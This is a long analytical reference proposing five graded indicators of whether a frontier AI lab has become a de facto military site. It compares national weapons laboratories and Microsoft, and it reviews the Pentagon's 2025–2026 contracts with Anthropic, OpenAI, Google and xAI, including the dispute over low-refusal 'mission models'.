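# Indicators that a frontier AI lab has become a de facto military site

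## What would make an AI lab a military site

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best-known American ones. They sell to businesses and the public, and also to armed forces and intelligence agencies. A lab could become very closely tied to the military or intelligence agencies without changing its legal form. In the extreme case, it would become a de facto military site, a place that is legally private but where military or intelligence authorities in practice decide what the staff build, who may see it and how others use it.

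Five indicators can help an outsider tell how far a given lab has gone: control of the weights, classified work, chain-of-command authority, funding dependence and publication restrictions. (Weights are the numbers that a trained model consists of; whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it.)

Whether an AI lab has become a military site matters because outsiders can check a company in ways they cannot check an army. Regulators can demand its documents, independent testers can examine its products, employees can quit and talk to reporters, and lawsuits can force it to disclose its contracts. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but the Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI,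 uses "securitisation" for the general process in which officials recast an issue as an existential threat and a narrower circle then decides it, outside the usual debate, disclosure and oversight. Outsiders who still treat a lab that has become a military site as an ordinary company will keep asking for test results that its staff may no longer be free to share.

Much thinking about AI risk also rests on the premise that dangerous AI capability first exists in civilian hands, not in a military or intelligence programme. If that is right, people who want early warning should watch companies.

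There is decent support for the premise that the most advanced AI is in civilian hands. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of what a state-run programme to build human-level AI would need, starts from the observation that private firms develop powerful AI with very little government oversight, in contrast to the history of nuclear weapons and space exploration. The US defence department, now called the Department of War (2026), planned on the same basis in its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race fuelled by commercial innovation and ordered officials to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, so the public gets at least those models first. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so its public text can't establish what other models exist. The premise weakens as labs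 turn military, because AI held by a company can then no longer be assumed to be in civilian hands.

### Secrecy, clearances and contracts

Classification is the legal system a government uses to restrict access to information. The United States has three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and officials choose a level based on how much disclosure could harm national security. They may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Research that a lab funds itself and runs on its own machines therefore normally can't be classified. However, nuclear weapons data are secret by statute no matter who produces them, and the patent office can impose a secrecy order on a private invention. Most other AI research can be classified only if it already has a tie to the government, usually a contract.

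A security clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Access to each piece of information also requires a need to know. A company needs its own facility clearance before it can do classified work. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the Pentagon, says that a Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it Top Secret facility and personnel clearances. Anthropic also built separate "Claude Gov" versions of its Claude models for national security customers, partly because the standard versions may refuse to handle classified material. A facility clearance is weak evidence of how much classified work a company does, since most of its staff may never see a secret.

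A prime contractor deals with the government directly, and subcontractors work for the prime. Many AI models reach the armed forces through an intermediary. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a market in which contractors with security clearances and system integrators, which assemble working systems for government clients, stand between the agencies and the model makers. Much of the secret work may therefore take place at the integrator.

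The government has wide powers under ordinary contracts. According to Anthropic's brief, an agency can end a contract because that suits the government, order changes within the contract's general scope, decline to award new work, and in extreme cases debar a supplier from all federal contracts. The government holds these powers as a customer, and none of them lets an official tell a lab's researchers what to work on.

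### Two earlier accounts of state control

Governments have a motive to move closer to the leading labs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* points out that these labs understand what they are building better than regulators do. A sudden advance may therefore catch the state unprepared.

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government would not seize the labs in a new Manhattan Project. They thought taking over companies of that size would be very hard legally and financially, and that officials would fear losing the pace that private competition brings. They instead expected "soft nationalization", in which the state gains increasing control over private labs through contracts, rules and pressure, without owning them. They sorted the possible measures into thirteen sets. The mildest measures include incident reports and government liaisons inside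 labs. Stronger ones include limits on training runs and customers, compulsory clearances for staff, and classification of research. The list also includes share purchases, up to a full buyout, as the most extreme option.

Soft nationalization has held up well as a forecast, but it does not measure how military a lab has become. A windfall tax on AI profits and a secret weapons project both count as state control, so a lab could come under extensive state control without any military involvement. In one of their scenarios, an arms race with China in 2029, the government requires labs to commit substantial resources to military AI, demands clearances for key researchers and puts its own people on company boards. They rate this as "medium" control, which leaves open whether such a lab is still civilian. They also accepted an early objection that some of the milder measures hardly count as nationalization.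 The term's meaning has since changed too. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and "hard" to mean outright government ownership.

Paul Triolo's essay of June 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, gets closer to the point. Triolo drops ownership as the main issue and asks who has custody of a model, who controls access to it, who may release it and who has the last word on its use. He expects control to grow in three stages:

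- Visibility: labs must report on their models, computing clusters and security incidents, and officials evaluate the models.
- Conditional permission: the state gets access to training runs, gates some deployments, restricts the release of weights and has a say over high-risk cyber and biological capabilities.
- Operational integration: labs run classified development streams, depend on defence and intelligence purchases, set aside capacity at the government's direction, and keep selected models in secure facilities.

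The government would formally seize a lab only if all this failed, or after a crisis. Triolo names four events that could speed up the process: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. He thinks the result would probably resemble the existing defence industry, with private owners, public dependence, security-cleared staff and government priority in a crisis.

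Events have not followed the order of these stages. Claude was already in use on classified systems (operational integration) before the government first tried to hold back a finished model in June 2026 (conditional permission). Assigning each lab a single stage would hide that. The stages also don't measure how much of a lab's work is military, so a lab with one small classified project and a lab that does little else would both be at operational integration. Triolo's trigger of military dependence concerns how much the armed forces need the labs, but how much a lab needs the armed forces bears more directly on whether the lab can say no.

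### What a good indicator has to do

An indicator is useful only if it scores high at recognised military laboratories and low at plainly civilian ones. Private management fails this test because it doesn't show that a lab is civilian. A company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, for the US nuclear weapons agency.

An indicator must also be visible to outsiders, for example in laws, contract notices, court filings, job advertisements or the lab's own publications. The classified annex to Hegseth's memorandum might reveal more than any of these, but outsiders cannot use it to score a lab.

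A lab may also exaggerate its military ties to attract defence customers, or understate them to avoid alarming its staff or foreign buyers. An 18-month vetting process and a court filing deserve more weight than a press release, because vetting takes much more effort and a false statement in a court filing carries penalties.

Finally, ordinary contractors should not meet the criteria for a military site. Many firms sell the Pentagon office software, cloud storage or meals, and some of them have staff with security clearances, but nobody considers their offices military bases. A rule that treated any defence contract or clearance as a sign of militarisation would include them all.

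None of the five indicators passes all four tests equally well. Chain-of-command authority probably separates military from civilian sites best, but it is among the hardest to observe. Military funding is easier to trace, but counting small amounts would include much of the economy. These differences are a reason to grade each indicator instead of answering yes or no.

### The five indicators and their levels

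The scale below is this reference's own. No government or court uses it, and the boundaries between levels, including the percentages, are judgement calls. Broadly, 0 means absent, 1 means voluntary or marginal, 2 means binding or substantial for part of the lab, and 3 means the state decides for the whole lab.

| Indicator | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the weights | The state has only the access that any customer can buy | The lab agrees to give officials copies or early access, and could decline for its next model | For some models the state can compel access, alteration or a halt to release | The state decides who holds, alters and releases the lab's leading models |
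| Classified work | None | A small cleared team supports finished models on classified systems | Whole projects, including some research or training, run under classification | The lab develops its leading models as classified work |
| Chain-of-command authority | Officials act only as customers or regulators, as with any firm | Officials advise or sit in on projects, and managers may refuse | Officials can give binding orders on certain projects or staff | Officials set the research programme and can replace the leadership |
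| Funding dependence | No military or intelligence money | Less than about a tenth of income, which the lab could give up | About a tenth to a half, or enough that a major division would close without it | More than half, or the lab could not train its next model without it |
| Publication restrictions | The lab alone decides | The lab consults officials and sometimes holds work back by choice | Officials must approve papers in some fields or by some staff | No technical work appears without official approval |

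Control of the weights covers who has the finished model, who can change it and who releases it. Evidence comes from contract terms, government orders, court documents and, when a model suddenly disappears from the market, its customers.

Classified work refers to how much of the lab's activity is covered by government secrecy rules. Outsiders can see security clearances, job advertisements that require them, and special product lines such as Claude Gov. The type of work that is classified matters most. A team that installs a finished model on a secret network leaves the rest of the company as open or closed as before. If the lab moves the training of its next leading model onto such a network, outsiders lose sight of the model's capabilities before they have been developed.

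Chain-of-command authority is the power to give orders that a lab's managers must obey about what to build, with whom and how. The best evidence of it is how a lab responds to a demand it dislikes. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, a contract standard under which the supplier sets no limits beyond the law. The Pentagon cancelled an arrangement worth up to $200 million and barred the company from defence work. Despite these heavy losses, Anthropic's managers could keep refusing, which an officer given a lawful order cannot do. Appointments also matter, but a retired general on a lab's board is weak evidence unless someone in government can remove the other directors.

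Assessing funding dependence means estimating what would happen to the lab if the military money stopped. Contract announcements can overstate this dependence because the headline figure is usually a ceiling. A contract for "up to $200 million" over two years sets the most the government may spend, and the lab may receive far less. Intelligence budgets are also largely secret. A state shareholding counts as funding dependence if the lab needs the capital. Any power over management that comes with the shares belongs under chain-of-command authority.

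Publication restrictions are the easiest indicator to misread. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that military contracts and dual-use laboratories, which serve both civilian and military ends, can bring research departments partly under national security interests and affect what they may publish. But frontier labs also keep methods secret from competitors, and the two kinds of secrecy look the same from outside. A gap in a lab's publications is therefore weak evidence of military control. A contract clause that requires official review, a researcher's account of a blocked paper, or a sudden halt to publication in one field while it continues in others would be much better evidence.

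Scoring follows three rules. Each power counts only once, so an order to withhold a model falls under control of the weights, and an order to withhold a paper falls under publication restrictions. Each score should be listed with the agency that holds the power, because a trade ministry that blocks exports is not a military body, even if it cites national security. Where outsiders cannot see what a lab does, the score should be a range. Classified work of unknown extent might be scored "1 to 2", since a 0 based only on the absence of leaks would reward secrecy.

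The five scores are not summed because some indicators are closer to the definition than others. A 3 for chain-of-command authority nearly meets the definition on its own. A 3 for funding dependence with low scores elsewhere describes a supplier with one big customer, which is precarious but common in the defence industry.

### Four powers over the weights

Control of the weights can be divided into four powers that different parties can have: holding a copy, using the model, altering it, and deciding on its release. Holding a copy depends on where the file is stored. Using the model requires only a connection to a machine that runs it and terms that allow the use. To alter a model, usually by training it further, a government needs either the lab's cooperation or the file, skilled staff and computing power. Release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made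 available, can rest on law alone.

A government agency that queries a model through an ordinary cloud service possesses neither the model nor the hardware it runs on. An agency can also run a model on the government's own hardware. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. OpenAI remained the model's developer and continued to decide what to sell to other customers.

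Anthropic's brief describes the same split from the lab's side. The company says that once Claude is inside a secure government system, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see how the Pentagon uses it. By its account, it can influence the model only before deployment, through training and while the government tests the result. Anthropic was defending itself against the charge that it could sabotage military operations, and the Pentagon maintains that the company can still affect its models after delivery. Even if Anthropic's account is correct, the lab's loss of control over a copy does not show that the Pentagon can retrain it. A contract may forbid retraining, or the Pentagon may lack the necessary staff.

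A lab's terms of use can change when nothing else about it does. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Such a clause widens what the military may do with a model, but gives it no new ability to change the model and no say over the lab's other customers.

Pre-release access lets the government test or use a model before the public can, but on paper the lab still decides when to release it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for this access. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before it goes to other trusted partners, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a law firm's summary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. The arrangement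 is still closely tied to national security. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, administers the classified benchmarks.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two of its newest models. According to RUSI, the company cut off all customers to comply. The department relied on its authority over exports and did not need a copy of the weights.

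The difference between controlling a deployed copy and controlling the lab grows with time. The copy is "static", as the brief puts it, while the lab goes on training better models. At a May 2026 hearing on Anthropic's case, Judge Gregory Katsas remarked that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If he is roughly right, the government's copy loses much of its value within a year, and the Pentagon has to go back to the lab for a new one. Hegseth's insistence on new models within 30 days suggests that the Pentagon agrees.

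A state that held every model a lab had finished, but had no say over the lab's next training run or release, would still be a customer with a large archive. The most far-reaching power the state can exercise without the lab's consent sets the level. Copies or access that the lab provides by agreement stay at level 1.

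## How recognised military laboratories are run

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs nuclear warheads. MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts develops radars, missile-defence software and drone interceptors for the Pentagon. Both are generally recognised as military laboratories, although a company runs the first and a university the second. Microsoft also holds classified contracts, but few people would call its headquarters a military site. The two laboratories should therefore score high on the five indicators, and Microsoft should score low.

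Livermore and Lincoln don't train frontier models, so the closest equivalent to control of the weights is control of an institution's main product. This covers who holds the design, who may change it and who decides where it goes.

### Lawrence Livermore

Livermore is a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, meaning the state owns the site and pays a company to run it. The Department of Energy owns the 7,617 acres, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025). A private company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, employs the roughly 9,300 people who work there. The firms and institutions behind the company are the engineering firm Bechtel, the University of California and two nuclear and defence contractors, BWXT and Amentum, according to the laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026). The company's customer is the National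 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

The government can replace a laboratory's operator much more easily than the laboratory itself. In June 2018 NNSA hired Triad to run Los Alamos, Livermore's sister laboratory. The contract, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017), covers the handover and the previous operator's obligations. The site, the weapons programmes and most of the staff stay in place after a handover like this. An AI company such as Anthropic owns its models and employs its researchers itself, so the government couldn't change its management by hiring a different operator.

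The government also sets Livermore's programme in detail. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) lists the laboratory's weapons modernisation funding by warhead. The W87-1 received $271 million in fiscal 2025 and $151 million in 2026, and the president asked Congress for $189 million for 2027. Funding for the W80-5 fell from $12.8 million to zero in a year. Livermore's managers can argue for a different split, but once Congress has passed the budget, they can't move a warhead's money to cancer research on their own.

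Every year NNSA grades the operator against goals set out in an evaluation plan, and publishes the result in documents such as its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025). The operator's fee depends on the grade. Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by a local group critical of the laboratory, puts the fee for fiscal 2025 at $46.6 million out of a possible $51.1 million. The fee is what the company earns for running the laboratory, so it loses money if it misses NNSA's goals, although even the full fee would be only about 1.4 per cent of Livermore's funding.

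Livermore keeps some freedom. It has a fund for research it chooses itself, which the lab's *FY24 LDRD Annual Report* describes as its most important resource for such work. Its supercomputers have helped to find three cancer drug candidates that are now in early trials. But its long-term direction still follows its customer, NNSA, and managers have drawn up goals for the next five to seven years to fit the agency's plans (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

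None of this involves military discipline. Livermore's staff are civilians who can resign, and NNSA is a civilian agency that gives its instructions through a contract. Requiring uniforms or courts martial for a 3 in chain-of-command authority would exclude a laboratory that designs nuclear warheads. Livermore gets a 3 because officials decide which weapons it works on and can bring in another operator.

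The Pentagon supplied only $380 million, about a tenth, of Livermore's $3.7 billion in funding in fiscal 2025, so counting Pentagon money alone would put the laboratory at the very bottom of level 2. NNSA's weapons branch, Defense Programs, supplied another $2.4 billion, or 64 per cent, bringing the combined share to 75 per cent. Adding NNSA's money for nonproliferation and site security would raise it to about 87 per cent. The Department of Energy's science office provided 3 per cent.

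An agency's function therefore determines whether it counts as military here, whatever department it belongs to. NNSA's weapons branch is part of an energy ministry but counts as military because it makes warheads for the armed forces. Los Alamos is a stronger example. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, an advocacy group's chart based mostly on official budget figures, puts nuclear weapons at 86 per cent of the $7 billion requested and science programmes at 0.61 per cent.

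### What the weapons laboratories publish

Staff at the weapons laboratories must submit their papers for review before publishing them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What are LA-URs?*, a library page archived in 2009, explains that reviewers check papers for sensitive information before the public may see them. The reviewers may work for the contractor, but they apply the government's secrecy rules.

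The check can also fail in a way that harms the author. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 4* describes an inspector general's draft report about an article by a Los Alamos employee, apparently a researcher named Doyle. Reviewers cleared the article for publication twice before officials decided that it contained classified information. The draft report blamed a classification officer for failing to issue guidance on how to interpret the rules. A researcher who follows the procedure may therefore still not know whether it is safe to publish.

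Recognised military laboratories still publish a great deal. COKI, which tracks open access to research, counts about 36,000 publications from Livermore between 2000 and 2023, or roughly 1,500 a year, and 65 per cent of them are free to read. Los Alamos states in a notice attached to articles such as *RASSTI for NSRC Article* that it "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish".

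A long list of papers is poor evidence that a lab is civilian. Livermore gets a 3 for publication restrictions because its technical work has to pass a review under government rules, though most outsiders would never notice the effect on its output. An AI lab could keep publishing hundreds of papers a year under the same arrangement.

### Lincoln Laboratory

Lincoln Laboratory is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a term defined in the government's purchasing rules under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An FFRDC meets a special, long-term research need that neither government staff nor existing contractors could meet as well. It gets more access than a normal contractor to government data, employees and facilities, and to other suppliers' confidential information. In return, it must work in the public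 interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it. A university, a nonprofit organisation or an industrial firm may run an FFRDC, but a firm must keep it as a separate unit.

Since 1 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used a shorter version of these rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2025), as the Department of War's *Class Deviation* requires. The basic idea is unchanged, but the new text forbids FFRDCs from using their privileged access to compete with private firms, whereas the older text stated only that this was not the intent.

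The sponsor and the centre must have a written sponsoring agreement. It sets out the centre's purpose, what happens to its assets if the relationship ends, how it may use leftover money, and whether it may accept work from anyone else. It also bars the centre from competing with other organisations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. The ban doesn't cover the parent organisation, so MIT can still bid. Despite the ban, Lincoln may answer government calls for proposals that promote research or technology transfer. An agreement lasts at most five years, and before each renewal the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre and whether someone else could do the job.

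FFRDC status shows that an institution is unusually close to the state, but not that it is military. Los Alamos has this status, and so does NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds planetary probes. The sponsor shows which part of the state the institution is close to.

The Pentagon sponsors Lincoln Laboratory. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), MIT runs the laboratory under an Air Force contract on a "no-loss, no-gain" basis, so the university isn't supposed to make money from it. The latest contract has a ceiling of $12.2 billion up to March 2030, according to the Pentagon notice reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *Contract Award*. The Air Force awarded it without competition and initially committed $400,000. Most of the work takes place on Hanscom Air Force Base.

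Lincoln puts the Pentagon's share of its funding at 94 per cent, while MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory* gives 90 per cent. Both figures are far above the half that level 3 requires, so the difference doesn't affect the score. Even Lincoln's money for exploring its own ideas comes from the Pentagon's research office. About 30 per cent of the projects that sponsors pay for each year grew out of this early research, so that money also affects Lincoln's future programme.

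Officials have a say in Lincoln's work through a Pentagon committee, which each year reviews the laboratory's five-year plan and its proposed projects for the following year. In 2025 the committee's members included the heads of the Missile Defense Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. But the laboratory drafts the proposal, and MIT appoints the director and has its own advisory board. This makes Lincoln somewhat more independent than Livermore, so a score of 2 to 3 for chain-of-command authority seems fair.

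Control of Lincoln's products is also mixed. In 2025 it handed over 55 technologies to government sponsors or to contractors the sponsors had chosen, made nine commercial deals and released 22 open-source projects. An open release can also be a government decision. Lincoln released one of the 22 projects, a tool called Igloo for finding security flaws in devices such as routers, because its government sponsor asked it to.

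The share of Lincoln's work that is classified isn't public, so its score for classified work is a range of 2 to 3. The Air Force has given it the highest rating for protecting secrets 19 years in a row, which shows that it handles them routinely but gives little indication of how many it has. Publication restrictions also score 2 to 3. Lincoln's public papers commonly carry a statement that they have been approved for release, but it is hard to tell from outside whether every paper needs one.

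### Microsoft as the control case

Microsoft does a lot of secret military business compared with most firms. It runs separate cloud data centres for Secret and Top Secret government work, with staff who hold security clearances. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion until 2028.

Defence work brings in a small share of Microsoft's revenue. The company doesn't publish its defence revenue, but according to its annual report for fiscal 2025, total revenue was about $282 billion and no single customer accounted for more than a tenth. If Microsoft won the whole $9 billion and its three rivals got nothing, it would earn about $1.6 billion a year over five and a half years, or 0.6 per cent of its revenue. The Pentagon also buys other Microsoft products, often through resellers, so the real share could be higher. It is probably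 still a few per cent at most, and Microsoft would survive without it.

The Pentagon has only a customer's powers over Microsoft, so the score for chain-of-command authority is 0.

The scale's level 2 for publication restrictions is too broad. It covers official approval of papers "by some staff", and anyone who has worked with classified material must get approval before publishing on that subject. Read literally, that gives a 2 to Microsoft and almost every other firm that employs cleared researchers. Level 2 should apply only where officials must approve research that the company would otherwise have been free to publish. Microsoft would then score 0 to 1.

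### Which indicators tell them apart

| Indicator | Lawrence Livermore | Lincoln Laboratory | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the weights (here, the main product) | 3: the state controls the warhead designs | 2 to 3: 55 government-directed transfers, but some commercial deals | 1: special cloud services, supplied by agreement |
| Classified work | 3: the main product is secret by law | 2 to 3: routine, but of unknown extent | 1 to 2: separate Secret and Top Secret data centres |
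| Chain-of-command authority | 3: NNSA sets the programme and picks the operator | 2 to 3: the Pentagon reviews all plans, MIT appoints the director | 0: officials act as customers |
| Funding dependence | 3: about 75% from Defense Programs and the Pentagon | 3: 90 to 94% from the Pentagon | 1: under 10%, probably far under |
| Publication restrictions | 3: review before release | 2 to 3: approval common, possibly universal | 0 to 1: only work tied to secrets |

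Classified work is the weakest of the five indicators for distinguishing the laboratories from the firm, because the score ranges for Lincoln and Microsoft meet at 2. If Microsoft doubled its Top Secret business, its score might rise to a clear 2, but its managers would still choose its products and its researchers would still choose their topics. A classified contract shows that a company has a customer with secrets, so one also has to know what share of the research falls under the contract and who decided that the research should happen.

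Open work under military direction is also common. In December 2022, a fusion reaction at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, released more energy than the laser had delivered to the target, and the result was reported around the world. The facility's experiments also supply data for checking the computer codes that simulate nuclear weapons, which is a large part of why NNSA pays for it. Judged by secrecy alone, the facility would look less military than Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, and that seems clearly wrong.

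The laboratories differ most from the firm on control of the research programme, scoring 3 and 2 to 3 against the firm's 0. But this indicator isn't enough on its own either. NASA, a civilian agency, has similar control over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so the score means little unless the controlling agency is named too.

Funding separates the three institutions almost as well, and its figures are easier to find. It would be a less reliable indicator for a company such as Lockheed Martin, which earns most of its revenue from the US government but owns its factories and appoints its own executives. Lockheed Martin would score 3 for funding dependence and lower for authority. The three institutions were chosen because their status is clear, so comparing them can't show how to classify a company like that. A frontier lab with a growing defence business would probably be hard to classify for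 the same reason.

A lab could hardly become an FFRDC in secret. Unless a law requires the change, the sponsor has to publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract and ask for comments. If Pentagon money pays for a new centre, the sponsor must also report to Congress and wait 60 days. The ban on competing would be awkward for a company that sells AI to other federal agencies, although it could put the centre in a separate unit and keep selling through the rest of the business.

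A lab that came under military direction informally would trigger none of these notices. The indicator would be an official body that reviews the lab's research plan every year and decides which projects get money or computing power. Outsiders would probably learn of it from a leaked contract or a former employee, since a private company has little reason to list the body's members in its annual report, as Lincoln does.

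## The Pentagon's contracts with four AI labs

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces. The terms were not public until 2026, when the news outlet The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents by suing under the US Freedom of Information Act. Officials blacked out much of the text, but the rest is the most detailed evidence so far of what frontier labs have promised the military.

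### What the labs agreed to do

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the four awards, worth up to $200 million each, on 14 July 2025. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. OpenAI described its deal mostly as office work: health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. In its notice of the same award, reproduced in the contracts database HigherGov, the Pentagon also mentioned warfighting.

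The contracts involve much more than software sales, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The prototypes were meant to improve military advantage, usefulness or decision-making across all the armed forces. Every agreement also provides for information sharing in both directions. The Pentagon may give the labs briefings on its missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets (test tasks with known answers). The labs give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief it on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials, in classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI.

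Engineers and policy experts from all four companies must take part in tabletop exercises, in which they play through a simulated situation. The labs must also forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise".

The mission briefings could affect what the labs build, since one stated purpose is to "inform development / release of technologies". The benchmarks could do the same less visibly. Engineers tend to improve what they can measure, and a test of military tasks shows them where a model does badly at those tasks. The improvements may then end up in the commercial model as well. The labs would still be responding voluntarily, because none of the provisions that The Intercept describes lets officials choose a lab's research projects, as the Pentagon committee that reviews Lincoln Laboratory's plans can.

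Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She said independent assessors should do the job. She seems right about the conflict of interest. But the arrangement also shows that in 2025 the Pentagon expected to learn about the next generation of models from the companies. It would have needed their forecasts less if it had been directing the research.

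Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, believes the contract terms have company engineers working in close coordination with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts support the claim of close cooperation. The passages The Intercept quotes are less specific about the uses, naming broad fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

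### OpenAI's agreement and its amendments

OpenAI's agreement began on 16 June 2025, a month before the joint announcement. It is an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules and that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The government committed $1,999,998 at the start. By the end of March 2026 it had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the value by one dollar, according to HigherGov. The money publicly committed was about 1 per cent of the ceiling.

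The work expanded faster than the published budget. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, the items a company must supply, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

OpenAI's agreement changed most on 27 February 2026, when the company agreed to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon was then breaking with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called OpenAI's deal "definitely rushed". Under the amended contract, OpenAI engineers work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. They may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare.

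The next day OpenAI published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language it quotes is weaker than that list. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes and rules out independent direction of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits, and that its technical controls add protection.

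On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans to their contract. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* asks why the administration accepted these limits after attacking Anthropic for seeking similar ones. One possible answer is that limits tied to existing law place few new restrictions on the Pentagon.

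### The dispute over "mission models"

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to rank enemy fighters as targets for drone strikes. A military customer may want a model that refuses less often.

One of the released documents, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, requires the company to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* cites a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

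OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase, that OpenAI rejected it, and that The Intercept received an early draft. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and asked for time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. Days later, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date.

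The evidence does not settle which side is right. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. But the Pentagon and OpenAI both now deny that the phrase is in force. OpenAI's denial covers every version of the contract, while the Pentagon's covers only "active" contracts and would be true even if a later version had replaced a signed one that contained the phrase. OpenAI and The Intercept are opponents in a copyright lawsuit, so neither is neutral. By OpenAI's own account, though, the Pentagon did ask for a model that rarely refuses.

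The disputed phrase no longer appears in the contract of 27 February, but the contract has the same heading on testing, evaluating and refining mission models. The government blacked out all the text beneath it. Khlaaf thinks that "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards, while OpenAI says that it does not supply models without safety training. An intermediate possibility is a model that discusses targets and secret documents but still refuses, for example, to help with a biological weapon. The hidden text might show whether OpenAI is building such a model.

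The government also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February contract. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

These documents omit some of OpenAI's work. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command that was active when OpenAI issued its March statement. The contract is larger than the sum publicly committed under the prototype agreement, yet it attracted almost no attention. The published record of these companies' military work probably has other gaps.

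### Eight suppliers for the classified networks

Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, drawing on Reuters, reports that at the start of 2026 Anthropic was the only major AI company with models on the military's classified networks, and that it provided them through other firms. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

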